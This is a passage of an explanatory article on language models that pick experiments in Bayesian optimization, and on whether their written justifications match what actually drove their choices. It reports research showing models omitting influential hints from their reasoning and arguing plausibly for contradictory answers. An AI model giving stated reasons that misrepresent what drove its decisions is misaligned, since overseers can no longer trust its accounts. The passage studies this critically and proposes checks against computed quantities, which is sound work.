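Some reasons describe a difference that hardly exists. Later in the same run, the language model picked the logarithm of expected improvement and said its scaling helps pinpoint further improvements. But taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the candidates, so ordinary expected improvement would give the same experiment the highest score. The logarithm only makes that experiment easier for the software to find when all the scores are tiny.

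On 50 problems (30 test functions and 20 machine-learning tuning tasks), LMABO's total regret was 9.7% lower than that of the best fixed acquisition function. Ngo and colleagues also counted words in the justifications. Those for exploratory rules often contained "exploration" or "stagnation", while those for exploitative rules often contained "exploitation" or "improvement". They conclude that the justifications can help people understand the decisions.

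The word counts are weak evidence for this. The prompt includes a suggestion to mention the balance between exploration and exploitation, and a language model that has already picked Thompson sampling will probably describe it as exploratory, whatever led to the pick. The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid rules that have failed to improve the result, and removing that instruction hurt performance more than removing any of the information tested. A switch explained as a need for exploration may therefore come from that instruction.

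### Do stated reasons match what drives the answer?

Research on language models in general suggests that a model's stated reason may omit something that influenced its choice. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it in an average of 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Similarly, if an experiment's description mentions that a supplier recommends a certain ligand, that remark could influence every proposal without appearing in any rationale.

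In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested language models without hints. They asked whether one thing was larger than another, then asked again with the two swapped. Some models answered yes to both versions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened with 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, the language model in BORA, and about 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which LMABO uses. The rate was only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, but the same model usually didn't mention the hints in the other experiment, so a low error rate on one test doesn't show that a language model's reasons are reliable in general. All these models are more than a year old, and the rates may not apply to current ones.

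For optimizers, the closest evidence comes from Ngo and colleagues, who changed one item of the summary at a time and recorded whether LMABO picked a different rule. Its choices were sensitive to every kind of information early in a run, but mostly to the best result near the end. A late justification based on length scales therefore deserves some doubt. Ngo and colleagues did not test the reasons directly by comparing the items that changed the choice with those cited in the justifications.

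### Comparing the text with the numbers

A chemist can still compare many stated reasons with quantities that the software can compute:

| Stated reason | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| "This region is uncertain" | σ at the proposal and over the rest of the range |
| "This should raise the yield" | μ and expected improvement at the proposal |
| "Nobody has tried anything similar" | Settings and result of the nearest experiment |
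| "We will learn a lot here" | Information gain, as a share of the best available |
| "More catalyst has helped so far" | Past results that differ mainly in catalyst loading |

The uncertainty σ should come from a Gaussian process, not from the language model. *Reproducibility Study of: Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025) tested a system in which a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, predicts experimental results itself. The model's uncertainty ranges were too narrow and contained the true result too rarely. Gaussian processes were the best calibrated of the methods compared.

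Suppose a language model proposes 92 °C and 2.5 mol% catalyst and writes, "We explore an uncertain region that may hide better conditions." Repeats scatter by 2 points, and the software computes the following:

| Quantity | At the proposal | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 3 | 9 at a typical setting |
| Predicted yield | 77% | 76% is the best yield so far |
| Nearest experiment | 90 °C, 3 mol% | This experiment gave the 76% |
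| Information gain | 0.59 nats | 1.63 nats at candidate B |

The proposal is close to the best known conditions, in a region where the model's uncertainty is already low. It may still be worth running for its predicted yield. But if the chemist agreed to set aside a day for exploration, B would provide nearly three times as much information.

The text can be right despite a mismatch. It may refer to an open question about the mechanism, which a surrogate fitted only to yields can't represent. In that case, the chemist can ask the language model to name the question and the result that would settle it.

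A match doesn't show that the stated reason is the real one, because σ can be high at a point that the language model picked for another reason. To test the stated reason, she can change the evidence it cites and run the prompt again, much like the behavioural tests for trained networks. Suppose the rationale cites earlier good results with L-cysteine. She replaces those results with mediocre ones in a copy of the prompt and runs each version 20 times, because answers to the same prompt vary. If the language model proposes L-cysteine 18 times with the real results and 17 times with the altered ones, those results had little influence. General chemical knowledge would be a likely explanation, since BORA's language model rated a mixture with L-cysteine highly before it had seen any data.

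A system can also make the language model's influence measurable from the start. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) introduces a method in which the language model names a promising region and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The software raises the surrogate's predicted mean in that region, leaves σ unchanged, and lets the acquisition function choose the next experiment. Averaged over the region, the increase equals the confidence times the standard deviation of the region's average yield.

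With a confidence of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 8 points, the average increase is 6 points. Suppose B lies in that region and gets this increase, while A is unaffected. B's score, μ + σ, then rises from 76 to 82, above A's 81. Without the language model's preference, A would have won by 5 points, so the chemist knows that the preference decided the choice, even if she can't tell what led to that preference.
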